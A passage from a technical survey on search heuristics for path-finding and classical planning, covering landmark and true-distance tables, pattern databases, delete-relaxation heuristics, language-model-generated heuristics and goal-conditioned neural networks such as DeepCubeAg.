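The first bound is the corridor correction, with L as the old goal. The second replaces the absolute difference in a network with one-way streets. The program uses the largest bound from any landmark. With 16 landmarks, it stores 32 numbers per junction. To save time, it can use only a few landmarks for each trip, such as the four that give the highest bounds between start and destination.

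Landmarks work best when they lie behind the destination. In the corridor, cell 0 would have been a much better landmark than cell 100, because the one-way bound from it is 50 − 40 = 10, the exact distance. One selection method therefore divides the map into sectors around its center and picks a distant junction in each.

Goldberg and Harrelson measured efficiency as the number of junctions on the shortest path divided by the number the search scanned. For random trips on the San Francisco area road network, which has 330,024 junctions, Dijkstra's algorithm reached 0.26%. A single landmark, which amounts to the distances to and from one old goal, raised this to 0.73%, and 16 landmarks raised it to 3.02%. On the largest network, with 6.7 million junctions, 16 landmarks cut the average time from 2.1 seconds to 0.13 seconds.

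Straight-line distance, the heuristic in Hart, Nilsson and Raphael's road-map example, also works for any destination and needs no tables, but it hardly helped. Its efficiency was 0.28% in the San Francisco area and it took twice as long as Dijkstra's algorithm, even though Goldberg and Harrelson had scaled up its estimates so much that the search sometimes returned routes that weren't the shortest.

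The landmark bounds averaged 96% of the true distance on the San Francisco roads. On a random graph with 4.2 million nodes they averaged 28.5%, and the best landmark method was less efficient there than a search from both ends with no heuristic. The bounds are tighter when the two places lie roughly in line with some landmark, which happens often on a road map but seldom in a random graph.

Sturtevant, Felner and colleagues (2009), in *Memory-Based Heuristics for Explicit State Spaces*, and Felner, Barer and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction-Based Heuristics with True Distance Computations*, study a family of such tables for undirected graphs. They call them true-distance heuristics, because the tables hold distances in the real state space and not, as in a pattern database, in a simplified one. The differential heuristic is the landmark idea again, with the bound |d(a, r) − d(b, r)| for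 each reference state r. The other two types divide the space into regions around the reference states:

| Type | What it stores | Estimate for a and b | Numbers stored for N states |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | every distance | exact distance | N² |
| Differential | each state's distance to k reference states | largest absolute difference | kN |
| Canonical | distances among k reference states, and each state's nearest one, C(a), with the distance to it | d(C(a), C(b)) − d(a, C(a)) − d(b, C(b)) | k² + 2N |
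| Border | shortest distance between any two of k regions, and each state's region and distance to its border | region distance + a's border distance + b's border distance | k² + 2N |

The canonical estimate is safe because a trip from C(a) to C(b) through a and b is at least as long as the direct trip. The border estimate is safe because, when a and b are in different regions, any path from a to b must reach the border of a's region, cross to the border of b's region and continue from there to b.

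On a 512 × 512 game map of small rooms, with 206,720 reachable cells, a full table would need 21 billion entries. The standard heuristic for such maps, Manhattan distance adapted to allow diagonal steps, led to 21,686 expansions per search. Ten reference states reduced this to 3,440, and 125 reduced it to 760. A perfect heuristic would need about 385, so 125 reference states brought most of the benefit with a thousandth of the full table's memory. The search with 125 reference states was only 12 times faster, though, because each estimate took up to 125 comparisons.

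With memory fixed at ten numbers per cell, search on room maps took 3,479 expansions with the differential heuristic and 5,472 with the best canonical heuristic. The canonical heuristic gave slightly higher estimates at the start of the search, 376 against 370 on average, but its estimates were poor near the edges of the regions, where the search spent much of its time. Rayner (2014) treats designing heuristics for arbitrary pairs of states as an optimization problem, in which the estimates should be as close as possible to the true distances while staying admissible and consistent.

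### Why true distances suit maps better than puzzles

A table of true distances from one reference state needs an entry for every state. That is easy for a game map, but the table would need about 10¹³ entries for the 15-puzzle and more than 10¹⁹ for Rubik's Cube.

Even when the table fits in memory, the estimates are weak in a space where the number of states grows exponentially with distance. Felner, Barer and colleagues show this for the canonical heuristic. Suppose the k reference states are spread evenly among N states, and the table of distances between them has k² = CN entries, or C per state. Each reference state's region then holds N/k states. If the region has radius r, the two subtractions can lower the estimate by up to 2r.

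On a map, the number of cells within a distance r grows roughly as r², so r = √(N/k). For the room map with C = 8, k is about 1,286 and r is about 13. The estimate loses at most about 26 steps on routes of 256 to 512 steps.

In a puzzle, the number of states within r moves grows roughly as bʳ, where b is the number of new states each state leads to. If the whole space has radius D, then N = bᴰ and

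r = log_b(N/k) = ½(D − log_b C)

The loss can reach 2r = D − log_b C. The estimate for two states at distance D can therefore be as low as log_b C, which is 3 moves if b = 2 and C = 8, regardless of the puzzle's size. Most states in such a space are near the edge of their region, so a loss this large is typical.

Experiments on the 8-puzzle, the 3 × 3 version with 181,440 reachable states, support this. With Manhattan distance alone, a search between two random states generated 3,000 nodes on average. Adding ten reference states reduced the average only to 2,570, and adding 200 reduced it to 833. The best version reduced it to 69, but used about 200 megabytes to store 1,120 numbers for each state.

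Pattern databases are stronger in spaces that grow exponentially, such as puzzles, than on maps. If an abstraction has f times fewer states than the original problem, the largest distance falls by only about log_b f moves in an exponential space with branching factor b, but by a factor of √f on a map. One pattern database for the 15-puzzle has about a million times fewer entries than the puzzle has states, yet its largest value is 55, compared with a true maximum of 80. On a game map, merging 11,614 cells into 3,455 cut the largest distance by about half, from 157 to 80. Most planning domains, including Blocksworld, grow like puzzles, so the tables that give strong estimates for them are pattern databases, which are tied to a particular goal.

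### Renaming the pieces

In some puzzles, a table built for one goal can serve many others with no loss of accuracy. Suppose four tokens lie in a row, and each move rearranges the tokens by position, regardless of which tokens they are. A table holds the distances to 1234, but the new goal is 3142. Renaming token 3 as 1, token 1 as 2, token 4 as 3 and token 2 as 4 turns the new goal into 1234. The same renaming turns the state 2413 into 4321, so the table entry for 4321 is the exact distance from 2413 to the new goal.

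Felner, Zahavi and colleagues (2005), in *Dual Lookups in Pattern Databases*, used renaming to get several estimates from one pattern database while the goal stayed fixed. In TopSpin, one of their test problems, each move reverses four neighboring tokens in a ring of 17 numbered tokens. Their database covered nine tokens, and renaming the tokens let them use it for other groups of nine. With one ordinary lookup per state, the average search generated 40 million nodes and took 68 seconds. Eight lookups in the same database, along with a method for passing high estimates to neighboring states, reduced this to 82,606 nodes and 0.94 seconds.

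Renaming pieces to reuse a heuristic for a new goal works only under strict conditions. *Dual Search in Permutation State Spaces* (Zahavi, Felner and colleagues, 2006) requires every state to be an arrangement of the same fixed pieces, and every move to rearrange the contents of locations regardless of which pieces are there. It also requires every move to be reversible at the same cost. Dual search needs this last condition, but renaming does not.

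Rubik's Cube meets the conditions. Renaming the stickers can make any reachable target arrangement match the solved cube, so Korf's tables would work for all of them without another hour of computation. In the 15-puzzle, the moves depend on where the empty square is, so only the tiles can be renamed. A table for the standard goal covers every reachable target arrangement with the empty square in the same corner, but not the others. In the Towers of Hanoi, renaming the disks would change which moves are legal, because a large disk may not sit on a smaller one.

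Planning domains allow some renaming too, because action schemas treat objects of the same kind alike. In the three-block tower, renaming b3 as b1, b1 as b2 and b2 as b3 turns the new goal on(b3, b1) into the old goal on(b1, b2), so the old table gives exact distances again. In the truck problem, swapping the names of the two packages turns the new goal into the old one. The summed tables then give the true cost of 8 from the end of the old plan, whereas the triangle inequality gave only 4.

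But both of these new goals had the same form as the old ones. If the truck had to bring both packages to B, renaming the packages would not help, and B cannot trade names with A or C because it is the only place with two neighbors. Similarly, renaming the blocks cannot turn a Blocksworld goal with two on atoms into a goal with one. Felner, Barer and colleagues note that the puzzles in which one pattern database serves many goals are special cases.

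## Generating a fresh heuristic from each problem

A heuristic generator is a procedure that takes a problem, including its goal, and returns a heuristic for that goal only. The generator works for any goal in the domain, including goals that renaming the pieces cannot handle, such as bringing both packages in the truck problem to B.

### Delete relaxation

The best-known generators ignore everything that actions make false, so an atom that becomes true stays true. Planning researchers call this delete relaxation. After the truck drives from A to B in the relaxed problem, it is in both places. After it loads a package, the package is on board and still on the ground.

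In the original truck problem, the truck and package 1 start at A, package 2 starts at C, and the packages have to trade places. The shortest plan has 8 actions. The shortest relaxed plan has 6: load package 1, drive to B, drive to C, unload package 1, load package 2, and unload it at A. It doesn't need the two drives back because, in the relaxed problem, the truck is still at A after it drives away.

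The cost of an optimal relaxed plan, written h⁺, is an admissible heuristic. If preconditions only require atoms to be true, removing delete effects never makes an action inapplicable. Every real plan is therefore also a relaxed plan, so h⁺ cannot exceed the cost of an optimal real plan. But computing h⁺ is NP-hard, so most planners use faster approximations.

Two of these, h-max and h-add, come from Bonet and Geffner. Starting from a state s, the program estimates the cost c(p) of making each atom p true. Atoms already in s cost 0. For any other atom,

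c(p) = min over all actions a that add p of [cost(a) + C(a)]

where C(a) combines the costs of the preconditions of a. For h-max, C(a) is the largest of these costs, and for h-add it is their sum. The program repeats the calculation until no value changes, then combines the costs of the goal atoms in the same way.

In the truck problem, getting the truck to C costs 2 and getting package 1 on board costs 1. Unloading package 1 at C requires both, so delivering it there costs 1 + 2 = 3 with h-max and 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 with h-add. Delivering package 2 to A costs 4 with either method. The estimate for the whole goal is therefore 4 with h-max and 8 with h-add.

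h-max is admissible, because every plan has to achieve the most expensive goal atom, but it ignores what the other goal atoms add to the cost. h-add treats the goal atoms as if each needed its own plan, so it counts the drive to C twice. Here its estimate equals the true cost only because the double counting happens to make up for the missing drives back.

h-FF, from Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel's FF planner of 2001, avoids this double counting by extracting an actual relaxed plan. It picks the cheapest action that adds each goal atom, does the same for that action's preconditions, and continues back to atoms that are true in s. Each action counts once. The plan it finds may not be the cheapest relaxed plan, so h-FF is not admissible.

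| Goal in the truck problem | True cost | h-max | h-add | h-FF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package 1 at C, package 2 at A | 8 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Package 2 at B | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Both packages at B | 7 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

The planner did not have to rebuild anything between these rows, because the atom costs for a given state do not depend on the goal. The goal only determines which of those costs the program combines. In the last row, h-add overestimates, giving 8 when the true cost is 7.

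In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) ran 19 standard heuristics on 720 tasks, using greedy best-first search and allowing 30 minutes per task. h-add solved 352 tasks, h-FF 350, h⁺ 214 and h-max 153, while unguided search solved 116. Greedy search does not benefit from admissibility, so the comparison puts h⁺ and h-max at a disadvantage.

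Delete relaxation is at its worst when a plan uses up a resource. In the Spanner domain, a worker collects single-use spanners along a one-way corridor and tightens nuts at the far end. In the relaxed problem, one spanner can tighten all the nuts, so the worker can walk past the others and still reach the goal. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found that searches using h-add and h-FF each solved 30 of 90 Spanner tasks, as many as a search with no heuristic.

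### Choosing patterns for each instance

A planner can also build new pattern databases for each instance. Once the goal is given, the backward search is routine, but choosing the patterns is difficult. Haslum and colleagues' planner improved its patterns step by step, which often took nearly all of its running time.

Systematic enumeration takes every pattern up to a fixed size, except those that smaller patterns could replace with no loss of information. The number of patterns grows quickly with the size limit, from 2,028 across 40 tasks at a limit of two to 49,157 at a limit of three. A more selective version, SYS-SCP, keeps only the patterns that can raise the combined estimate. It kept 5,998 on the same tasks, but selecting them can take up to 100 seconds per task.

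SYS-SCP combines its tables by saturated cost partitioning. The planner goes through the tables in some order, gives each one only as much of every action's cost as it needs to preserve its distances, and leaves the rest for later tables. In the truck problem, whichever table comes first needs the full cost of every drive, so the estimate is 6 with package 1's table first and 8 with package 2's. Planners therefore try many orders. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the recommended settings for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, allow up to 100 seconds for finding patterns and 1,000 seconds for cost partitioning. The planner must repeat this work for each new goal, even if it has already solved a hundred similar problems in the same domain.

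### Evolving a pattern generator for each domain

*LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (Phung, Drexler and colleagues, 2026) moves much of this work to a training phase that runs once per domain. In that phase, a language model writes a Python program that takes a task's atoms, initial state and goal and returns a collection of patterns. The planner then builds the tables and combines them by saturated cost partitioning. The heuristic is admissible by construction because every pattern gives a lower bound. Useless patterns can therefore slow the search, but they cannot make A* return a suboptimal plan.

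The goal is an input to the program, so different goals lead to different patterns. The program for Blocksworld includes a rule that combines each goal atom with the atoms saying that its blocks are clear and the arm is empty. For the goal on(b3, b1), this rule returns the pattern

{on(b3, b1), clear(b3), clear(b1), arm-empty}

and for on(b1, b2) it returns the corresponding pattern for b1 and b2.

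An evolutionary search produces the programs, starting from a simple version in which each goal atom is its own pattern. In each of 100 rounds, the language model Kimi K2.5 receives an earlier program along with some of the best ones so far and writes a new variant. The system runs the variant on training tasks and scores it by number of expansions and search time. Phung and colleagues used 129 training tasks per domain from the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. They tested the best program for each of seven domains on 30 tasks from a separate benchmark set, Autoscale.

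They also tested whether the choice of atoms mattered by keeping the goal atoms and size of every evolved pattern but replacing all other atoms with random ones.

| Domain (30 tasks each) | All patterns up to size 3 | SYS-SCP | Evolved patterns | Evolved patterns, randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 16 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| Childsnack | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Floortile | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Miconic | 20 | 19 | 4 | 3 |
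| Rovers | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Satellite | 16 | 15 | 16 | 5 |
| Transport | 12 | 11 | 13 | 10 |
| Total | 75 | 74 | 61 | 41 |

The randomized patterns solved 41 tasks, about the same as the 40 that Phung and colleagues report for single-atom patterns. The evolved patterns solved 20 more, 11 of them in Satellite, so the improvement came from the choice of atoms.

The evolved patterns trail the two best baselines only because of Miconic, a domain in which a lift takes passengers to their floors. Without Miconic, they solve 57 tasks and each of the two baselines solves 55, a lead too small to mean much. Phung and colleagues think that patterns of size three already capture how passengers and floors interact, so enumerating them all works better than picking a few larger ones. The failure was not apparent during training, when the score improved more in Miconic than in any other domain.

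Elsewhere, the evolved patterns succeeded mainly because they were faster to evaluate. They led to fewer expansions than the complete set of patterns up to size three on only 15 of 55 tasks, and fewer than SYS-SCP on 11 of 59. But there were far fewer tables to look up. Across 40 tasks, there were 1,230 evolved patterns in total, compared with 5,998 for SYS-SCP. Evaluating a state was faster than with the complete set on 56 of 75 tasks and faster than with SYS-SCP on 50 of 75. Total search time, including building the tables, was shorter on 54 of 76 and 60 of 78 tasks, respectively. The exception was Childsnack, where patterns of up to 64 atoms also cut expansions by roughly a factor of ten.

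### Heuristics written directly as code

A language model can also write the heuristic. Corrêa and colleagues gave several models a domain's PDDL description, its smallest and largest training instances, and sample heuristics for two other domains. They ran the prompt 25 times per domain and kept the Python program that solved the most training tasks. The planner then used this program on every new instance without calling the model again.

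The heuristics written by DeepSeek R1 solved 373 of 720 test tasks in a planner written in Python, where h-FF solved 243. The best standard heuristic in Fast Downward, a much faster planner written in C++, was h-add, which solved 324. Generating all 25 candidates for a domain cost about 77 cents in total. Much of the gain came from Spanner, where the new heuristic solved 70 of 90 tasks. It uses the information that delete relaxation discards, by assigning a different spanner to each loose nut and adding a large penalty if there are too few spanners.

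These programs are not admissible. The one for Blocksworld adds 1 for every misplaced block and 2 for each block on top of it. If all ten blocks of a tower are misplaced, the estimate is 1 + 3 + … + 19 = 100, although taking the tower apart and building a new one requires at most 40 actions. Greedy best-first search uses only the order of the estimates, so their size does not matter. The resulting Blocksworld plans were consistently shorter than those found with h-FF.

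*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman, 2025) describes a planner that takes the problem as ordinary program code instead of PDDL, with one function that generates successors and another that tests for the goal. Delete relaxation cannot work with such functions because it needs a list of each action's preconditions and effects, but a language model can read the source code and write a heuristic from it. On 360 tasks with numeric variables, the planner solved 207 using the first program by GPT-4.1 that compiled in each case, and 247 in its best configuration. The best single standard heuristic solved 217, and a portfolio of six heuristics that its designers had selected on the same tasks solved 295.

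The approach also worked on two problems that are hard to express in PDDL, including a version of Pacman. There the best configuration solved 16 of 20 tasks, while breadth-first search solved 1. Tuisov and colleagues can also include the specific instance in the prompt, but then every new goal requires another call to the language model.

Gestrin and Seipp used language models to evolve heuristics that work in any domain. Their best program solved 368 of the 720 tasks, compared with 352 for h-add. The standard heuristics also did better here than in Corrêa and colleagues' tests, so the totals of 368 and 373 are not comparable. The search started from a heuristic that gives no guidance, but the winning program was a version of h-FF, which the models had evidently memorized. The program adds penalties for unmet goal atoms and for variables that the relaxed plan changes more than once. In the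 truck problem, these penalties raise the estimate from 6 to 19, when the true value is 8. The program is useless for optimal planning, but it covers new domains as well as new goals, and each evolutionary run cost only $16 to $33.

An inadmissible heuristic can still have a property that guarantees success. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) ask for heuristics that let hill climbing reach the goal without getting stuck. From any non-goal state reached by steps that each lowered the estimate, some next step must lower it again. If a program violates this condition on a training task, the language model receives the state where the program failed and tries again. The model generated an average of 3.4 programs per run, compared with a fixed 25 in the earlier method. The condition also held on nearly all of the much larger test tasks, although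 the method doesn't guarantee this.

### Landmarks, potentials and proofs

A landmark in planning is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan. (The map landmarks that Goldberg and Harrelson used are unrelated.) In the original truck problem, "package 1 in the truck" is a landmark, and a planner can estimate the remaining cost by counting the landmarks it has not yet reached. If the goal changes to "package 2 at B", package 1 no longer matters and the planner has to find a new set of landmarks.

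In *Revisiting Landmarks*, Hanou, Dumančić and de Weerdt (2026) replace these facts with statements that apply across a domain, such as "there is an empty truck" or "a truck is at its target cell". They arrange the statements in a graph with a loop that repeats while any package is undelivered. A new goal changes how often the loop runs, but not the graph. Their hand-built graphs for three domains worked on large instances. Their program can also learn a graph from a few small solved instances, but the learned graphs help with only some larger instances, and only if the program has found the loop.

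Generalized potential heuristics apply the same idea to numerical estimates. An ordinary potential heuristic is a weighted sum of simple features of the state, such as the value of one variable. *Higher-Dimensional Potential Heuristics for Optimal Classical Planning* (Pommerening, Helmert and Bonet, 2019) describes features that combine the values of two variables. Both kinds of feature refer to the variables of one task. *Generalized Potential Heuristics for Classical Planning* (Francès, Corrêa and colleagues, 2019) instead uses features that count the objects satisfying a logical condition. The number of packages away from their destinations, for example, is defined in every delivery problem, and a new goal changes only which packages it includes. For several standard domains, Francès and colleagues found weights that lead a greedy search to the goal in polynomial time on every instance.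 Such weights exist only for domains with a simple enough strategy.

Pereira and colleagues go further and prove that a heuristic is admissible for a whole domain. Their system, LeanPlan, has the language model GPT-5.6 Sol write both the heuristic and the proof in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The proof has to show that the heuristic is zero at every goal state and consistent, which together imply admissibility. For Miconic, the model produced

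h(s) = 2W + R + F

where W is the number of passengers still waiting, R is the number on board, and F is the number of other floors the lift has to visit. A waiting passenger has to board and leave, and a passenger on board only has to leave. Only passengers whom the goal requires the lift to serve count. If the lift is on floor 1 and one passenger is waiting on floor 2 to go to floor 3, the estimate is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, which is exact.

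With five minutes per task, LeanPlan solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion and 198 for LM-cut, a strong admissible heuristic based on delete relaxation. The Spanner domain accounts for 42 of LeanPlan's 60-task lead over Scorpion. Scorpion did better in four of the ten domains, including Miconic. LeanPlan solved 37 Miconic tasks to Scorpion's 40, a much smaller gap than the evolved patterns had in their own test. Writing a heuristic and its proof took an average of 70 minutes and cost about $17 per domain.

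The proof covers only tasks that meet certain assumptions about the objects, the initial state and the goal. LeanPlan checks these assumptions before each search and does not use the heuristic if any fails. Of 1,170 test tasks, including 270 from three new domains, three failed the check. All three were in Cisterns, a domain about moving water between tanks, where more varied training tasks might have led to a heuristic that covered them. An evolved pattern generator needs no such check because its estimates are lower bounds for any goal.

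### When a fixed table is better

The generators differ in how much of the work they repeat for every goal and how much information about the actions they need.

| Method | What it needs | Work done once | Work for each new goal | Admissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h-max | preconditions and add effects | none | new estimates during search | yes |
| h-add, h-FF | preconditions and add effects | none | new estimates during search | no |
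| SYS-SCP | preconditions and all effects | none | selecting patterns, building tables, dividing costs | yes |
| Evolved patterns | preconditions and all effects, training tasks | 100 rounds of evolution per domain | building tables, dividing costs | yes |
| Python heuristics | PDDL description, training tasks | 25 programs per domain | running the program's setup | no |
| LeanPlan | PDDL description, training tasks | a heuristic and a proof per domain | checking the assumptions, running the setup | yes, if the check succeeds |

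For a single problem with a new goal, h-FF or h-add is the easiest choice if the plan doesn't have to be optimal, because neither needs training or tables. However, both repeat their calculation for every state the search evaluates, whereas pattern databases need only one lookup per table. The calculation gets slow when there are many actions. In the Childsnack instance with more than 46 million applicable actions in its initial state, even a single estimate would take a lot of computation.

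A domain-specific program is worth its initial cost if it will be used on many problems with different goals. LeanPlan's $17 cost comes to less than two cents per problem over a thousand problems, and the program needs no further calls to the language model.

A fixed table is better when many starting states share one goal. A planner that selects patterns for 100 seconds on each of a thousand such problems would spend almost 28 hours on selection alone, while a planner that keeps the first set of tables would spend 100 seconds.

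## Training a network for one goal, or for any goal in the same state space

A neural network can replace a pattern database and use much less memory, because it computes an estimate from the state instead of storing one for every abstract state. Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues (2019), in *Solving the Rubik's cube with deep reinforcement learning and search*, describe DeepCubeA, whose Rubik's Cube network uses about 60 megabytes. The optimal solver they compared it with uses 182 gigabytes of tables. Both the network and the tables work for only one goal. Later networks take the goal as a second input, so one round of training can cover every goal in a state space.

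### Value iteration for a fixed goal

DeepCubeA learns by value iteration, a method that starts with wrong estimates and repeatedly corrects each one from its neighbors. The corrected estimate is

h′(s) = 0 if s is a goal state, and otherwise

h′(s) = min over all actions a of [c(s, a) + h(sₐ)]

where c(s, a) is the cost of action a and sₐ is the state it leads to. In a corridor with cells 0 to 4 and the goal at cell 4, the estimates develop like this if they all start at zero:

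| Updates | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Correct values spread outward from the goal, one cell per update. The goal appears only in the first line of the formula, yet every number in the last row depends on it. If the goal moves to cell 0, only the middle value is still right.

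Rubik's Cube has too many states for such a table, so DeepCubeA uses a network h_θ with weights θ. For each batch of training states, the program computes h′ and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error (h′(s) − h_θ(s))². The estimates used to compute h′ come from an older copy of the network, called the target network. The program replaces this copy only occasionally, because training is unstable if h′ changes with every weight adjustment.

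Random moves almost never solve a scrambled cube, so DeepCubeA generates each training state by starting from the solved cube and making a random number of random moves. The network's estimates become accurate first for cubes near the goal and then for cubes farther away.

The goal fixes where the network's estimate is zero and determines which states the network trains on. Because the goal shapes all the weights during training, a user can't replace it separately afterward, and a new goal requires new training. According to NVIDIA, whose graphics processors were used, training the cube network took 36 hours and 10 billion examples.

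DeepCubeA solved all 1,000 test cubes, using a weighted A* search that expands thousands of states at once so that the graphics processors can evaluate them together. It found a shortest solution for 60.3% of the cubes. Another 36.4% of its solutions were two moves too long, and the rest were four. On the 24-puzzle, 97% of its solutions were optimal. It took an average of 19 seconds per puzzle, compared with 4,240 seconds for a search with additive pattern databases. Unlike that search, DeepCubeA does not guarantee an optimal solution, because its network can overestimate the distance to the goal.

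### Other sources of training distances

Value iteration needs no solved examples. In *Neural Network Heuristics for Classical Planning*, Ferber, Helmert and Hoffmann (2020) instead trained networks on distances to the goal taken from a conventional planner's plans. They trained a separate network for each planning task, with a fixed goal and state space. Their program took 200-step random walks from the initial state and ran a greedy search with h-FF from each state it reached. It then picked a random state from each resulting plan and recorded how many actions remained in the plan. Generating this data took up to 400 processor-hours per task.

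In seven of ten domains, the networks solved 92.2% of test instances and h-FF solved 91.6%. The networks usually needed far fewer expansions, but each evaluation took longer, so h-FF was faster in four of the seven domains. In the other three domains, the networks did badly. They solved no sliding-tile puzzles, and Ferber and colleagues blame the training plans, some of which were more than 2,500 moves long. When they used a better planner to generate the distances, coverage on one of these puzzles rose from 0% to 40%.

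Yu and colleagues search backward from the goal instead of using a planner, and take the number of steps back as the distance. If the goal leaves some variables open, one version of their program fills them in at random before the search starts, which can produce states that the real problem never reaches. For a puzzle about sorting 14 pancakes by flipping part of the stack, generating data and training took less than seven minutes. The network solved all 100 test instances, with a median time of 3 seconds. h-FF solved 48, with a median of 348 seconds, so the network made up for its training time after about two instances.

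| Method | Where the training states come from | Where the distances come from | How the goal enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCubeA | random moves back from the goal | estimates for neighboring states | start of each scramble, zero at the goal |
| Ferber and colleagues | plans found from random-walk states | the remaining length of each plan | goal given to the planner |
| Yu and colleagues | backward search from the goal | number of steps back | start of the backward search |

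Ferber and colleagues suggest using fixed-goal networks for a robot that has to replan because outside events keep changing its situation. They expected generalizing over goals to be "straightforward in principle", since the goal could be another input, but to require far more training data.

### Adding the goal as an input

In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how well an agent can do from a given state, which in path-finding amounts to a distance. In 2015, Schaul and colleagues proposed universal value function approximators, which are networks that take a goal state as well as the current state. Such a network does not have to encode one goal in its weights, but it needs training examples for many different goals.

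Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, turns failed attempts into such examples. Suppose an agent in the corridor from 0 to 100 aims for cell 100 and stops at cell 60. The program stores the attempt with cell 60 as the goal, because it is a valid example of reaching that cell.

Both methods were mainly used with goals that specify a single complete state, but many goals specify only part of a state. For example, a white cross on the white face of a Rubik's Cube fixes four stickers besides the center, and about 5 × 10¹⁵ states satisfy it. A network that accepts only complete states as goals would have to evaluate some of these states one by one and take the lowest estimate.

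Agostinelli, Panta and Khandelwal (2024), in *Specifying Goals to Deep Neural Networks with Answer Set Programming*, solve this problem by training on partial goals. Their system, DeepCubeAg, learns a goal-conditioned heuristic h(s, g), where g is a set of atoms. Each training example takes five steps:

1. Generate a random start state s. For Rubik's Cube, the program makes 100 to 200 random moves from the solved cube.
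2. Take a random walk from s. Its length is a random number from 0 to 30 for the cube, and from 0 to 1,000 for the sliding-tile puzzles and Sokoban.
3. Write the final state as a set of atoms. On the cube there are 54, one for the color of each sticker.
4. Remove a random selection of atoms. The remaining ones are the goal g, which the final state is certain to satisfy.
5. Compute the target min over a of [c(s, a) + h(sₐ, g)] with the target network, and adjust the weights to bring h(s, g) closer to it. As before, the distance is zero if s already satisfies g.

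Both sides of the update use the same goal, so information spreads between states with that goal, as it did in the corridor. Because all goals share the network's weights, training on one goal also changes the estimates for others.

In the truck problem, suppose a random walk from the original initial state loads package 1, drives to B, unloads it and drives back to A. The final state has three atoms: truck at A, package 1 at B and package 2 at C. If the program drops the first and third, the goal is "package 1 at B". The walk took four actions, but the shortest plan takes three because the truck doesn't have to return, so the length of the walk would be a poor target. The update gives the correct distance if the network's estimates for the neighboring states are right. Loading the package leaves 2 actions and driving to B first leaves 4, so the target is 1 + 2 = 3.

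The goal input has a slot for every sticker, with an extra value for "unspecified". At test time, the user sets a goal by filling in these slots, without changing the network's weights.

### Tests with random goals and the standard goal

Agostinelli, Panta and Khandelwal tested the network on 500 random pairs of start and goal for each puzzle, with a limit of 200 seconds. They generated these goals the same way as the training goals, but with walks of 1,000 to 10,000 steps. They also used the standard test positions from the DeepCubeA experiments, with the usual solved state as the goal.

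| Puzzle | Random goals solved by DeepCubeAg | Random goals solved by Fast Downward, best heuristic | Optimal solutions for the standard goal, DeepCubeAg | Optimal solutions for the standard goal, DeepCubeA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's Cube | 99.4% | 33.8% | 35.0% | 60.3% |
| 15-puzzle | 100% | 89.2% | 100% | 99.4% |
| 24-puzzle | 99.6% | 26.0% | 55.2% | 97.0% |

DeepCubeAg also solved every instance with the standard goal. Testing DeepCubeA on the random goals would have required a separate training run of more than a day for each goal.

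The random goals varied widely in difficulty. A goal could be a complete state or the empty set, which every state satisfies. On the cube, Fast Downward's solutions averaged about 7 moves and DeepCubeAg's averaged 15, compared with 22 for DeepCubeAg on the standard goal. Some of the 99.4% must therefore have been easy. Agostinelli, Panta and Khandelwal checked optimality only for the standard goals, so the results don't show how close the plans for random goals were to optimal.

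### The price of covering every goal

On Rubik's Cube, DeepCubeA generated 6.62 million nodes per cube and DeepCubeAg generated 2.44 million, so the drop from 60.3% to 35% may not come entirely from training for any goal.

The fixed-goal network also finds longer solutions when its search is smaller. In the supplement to the 2019 paper, Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues report tests on a separate set of cubes, which they used to choose the search settings:

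| Network and test set | Nodes generated per cube | Mean solution length |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCubeA, tuning cubes, smaller search | 1.99 million | 22.18 |
| DeepCubeA, tuning cubes, larger search | 5.58 million | 21.36 |
| DeepCubeA, test cubes | 6.62 million | 21.50 |
| DeepCubeAg, test cubes | 2.44 million | 22.03 |

When searching about two million nodes, the fixed-goal network found solutions no shorter than those of the goal-conditioned network. The comparison is rough because the cubes were different, but it suggests that search effort explains much of the gap.

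On the 24-puzzle, DeepCubeAg generated 338,000 nodes per instance, 19 times fewer than DeepCubeA's 6.44 million. Its solutions were about one move longer on average (90.47 compared with 89.49), but the share that were optimal was more than 40 percentage points lower. On the 15-puzzle, DeepCubeAg generated 21 times fewer nodes than DeepCubeA and still found a shortest solution every time. The experiments did not give both networks the same number of nodes, so they do not fairly measure what is lost by training for any goal.

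DeepCubeAg's cube network trained on 20 billion examples (2 million iterations of 10,000 each), twice as many as DeepCubeA. That is a modest increase for a network that has to handle every partial goal instead of a single goal. Ferber and colleagues' warning about the amount of data needed was too pessimistic, at least on these puzzles, presumably because distances to different goals have a lot in common.

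Fixed-goal solvers have improved since 2019. *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes* (Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues, 2025) describes a solver that found optimal solutions for more than 98% of standard cubes. It uses beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the most promising states at each step. *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks* (2026) reports better results than that solver's with beams of up to 512 states and similar results with beams of 4,096 or more. DeepCubeAg's 35% is far behind the best fixed-goal solvers, but the newer solvers also use different training and search methods, so this larger gap is even weaker evidence of how much performance is lost by training for any goal.

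On Rubik's Cube, renaming the stickers lets a fixed-goal network, like Korf's tables, handle other complete target arrangements without retraining. Partial goals require a goal-conditioned network, as do puzzles and planning domains where renaming is not enough.

### Goals written as logic programs

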